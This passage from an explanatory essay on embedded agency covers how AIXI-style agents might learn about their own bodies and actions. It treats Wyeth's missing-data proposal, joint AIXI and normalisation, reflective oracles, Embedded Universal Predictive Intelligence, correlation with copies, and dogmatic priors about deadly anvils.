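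Wyeth leaves AIXI's prior unchanged and treats the problem as one of missing data. Some of that data is the mismatch between the movements the agent chooses and those it actually makes, which the usual version of AIXI discards. The rest has to come from the engineers' harmless experiments. The proposal is therefore a more precise form of Xia's plan with the magnet. It answers much of Bensinger's point about scanners, because the agent can now learn that physical damage affects what it does, but the agent still has no hypothesis in which damage affects how it thinks.

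Readers of the proposal objected that humans avoid injuring themselves largely because of pain. People who can't feel pain sometimes blind themselves, and some die after jumping off a roof to impress their friends. Wyeth agreed that it would be sensible to lower the agent's reward when its body is at risk. The objection also weakens Bensinger's argument from human behaviour. No individual learns from its own death, but animals that ignored deadly risks left fewer descendants, so the survivors' offspring in effect inherited information about those risks. A child's fear of heights is therefore part of its prior at birth, but that prior reflects a great deal of data about death from earlier generations.

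### Agents that predict their own actions

One could also change the prior so that it covers AIXI's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Its hypotheses include programs in which the same laws produce both. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as the most direct way to make AIXI part of its world, and note that people had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

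Joint AIXI plans using calculations that none of its programs can carry out, so its hypothesis class may not include its own behaviour. Like the agent that considered only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.75 for a fair coin, it would then have no correct hypothesis. The usual convergence theorems don't apply, so Wyeth and Hutter study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In their simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI soon learns this, because the program that copies the action as the reward keeps its weight whatever the actions are. But for some uncomputable series of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns it properly. Its probability for the correct reward repeatedly drops below some fixed level less than 1, however long the series continues. This follows from a 2011 theorem about universal prediction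 when only some bits of a sequence follow a pattern.

The predictor does better after *normalisation*, which divides its probabilities for the next symbol by their sum so that they add up to 1. The normalised predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance.

Together, the two results imply that before normalisation, nearly all of the correct reward's shortfall from probability 1 is eventually missing probability. Suppose the predictor gives the correct reward a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving 0.299 missing. Normalisation raises the 0.7 to about 0.999. Since the normalised probability of the correct reward approaches 1, the wrong reward's probability must become negligible compared with the correct one's. If missing probability means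 death, joint AIXI keeps expecting to die in an environment that can't kill it.

Normalisation removes this false fear by eliminating missing probability. That helps with prediction, but it would also remove a justified fear of the anvil, unless the agent represented death in some other way, such as a black picture and a reward of 0 forever.

Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the series of actions that misleads it. Their negative result depends on data chosen to mislead joint AIXI, but such data can mislead it only because its hypothesis class may not contain the agent that is acting. A better prior would have to include that agent.

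### Putting the agent into its own hypothesis class

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a way to do this in 2015. They gave AIXI's programs access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is this program more than 50% likely to print a 1?" The program being asked about can use the same oracle.

This seems to invite a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A reflective oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. In this case it answers "yes" half the time, so the program prints a 1 half the time. The probability of a 1 is then exactly one half, which equals the threshold, so the oracle was allowed to answer at random.

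An AIXI with such an oracle can consider environments that contain another AIXI of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a computer can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

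*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents whose hypotheses are complete *universes*, programs that each produce both the agent's actions and its percepts. Such an agent therefore has to learn about itself and the world together. It predicts an action's consequences from what usually follows when an agent with its history takes that action. This requires it to give every possible action a nonzero probability, because an agent that was certain it would never drop an anvil could not predict what would happen if it did.

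The paper proves that, with suitable oracles, an agent's class of possible universes can include all computable universes and also universes that contain such agents. If the true universe is in the class, the agent's predictions about its own future history converge to the truth. Bensinger attributed AIXI's inability to regard itself as part of the world to its prior, but this result shows that not every universal agent has to make that mistake.

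The new prior also correlates the agent with others like it. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the agent and 1,000 bits to describe an environment that contains a copy of it. Describing both together might take only 1,050 bits, because the copy needs no second description. Up to a constant factor, the universal prior then makes this combination about $2^{950}$ times as probable as if the two were independent. What the agent learns about itself is therefore evidence about its copy, and vice versa.

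The paper uses this link to explain cooperation between similar agents, but the copies of AIXItl in one room also seem to have lacked it. An agent that expects similar machines to behave similarly could treat a smashed copy as evidence about its own future. *Self-AIXI*, an earlier agent, also predicts its own actions, but it lacks this link because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment.

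The choice of oracle affects how the agent represents death. When a program runs forever without producing an output, a reflective oracle may distribute the missing probability arbitrarily among ordinary outputs. A risk of death could then appear as a chance of some arbitrary percept. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces another oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the universal mixture's predictions and leaves the missing probability out of them. However, all agents that use it must share the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

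Even these agents can be as dogmatic as an AIXI that fears hell. The paper proves that for any environment and any fixed way of behaving, there are beliefs that make this behaviour look best and that the agent's experience never contradicts. An embedded agent might fear a harmless anvil forever, or believe that a deadly one is harmless until it drops it. The new prior lets the agent learn from a smashed copy, but how much it learns depends on how strongly that prior connects the copy's fate with the agent's.
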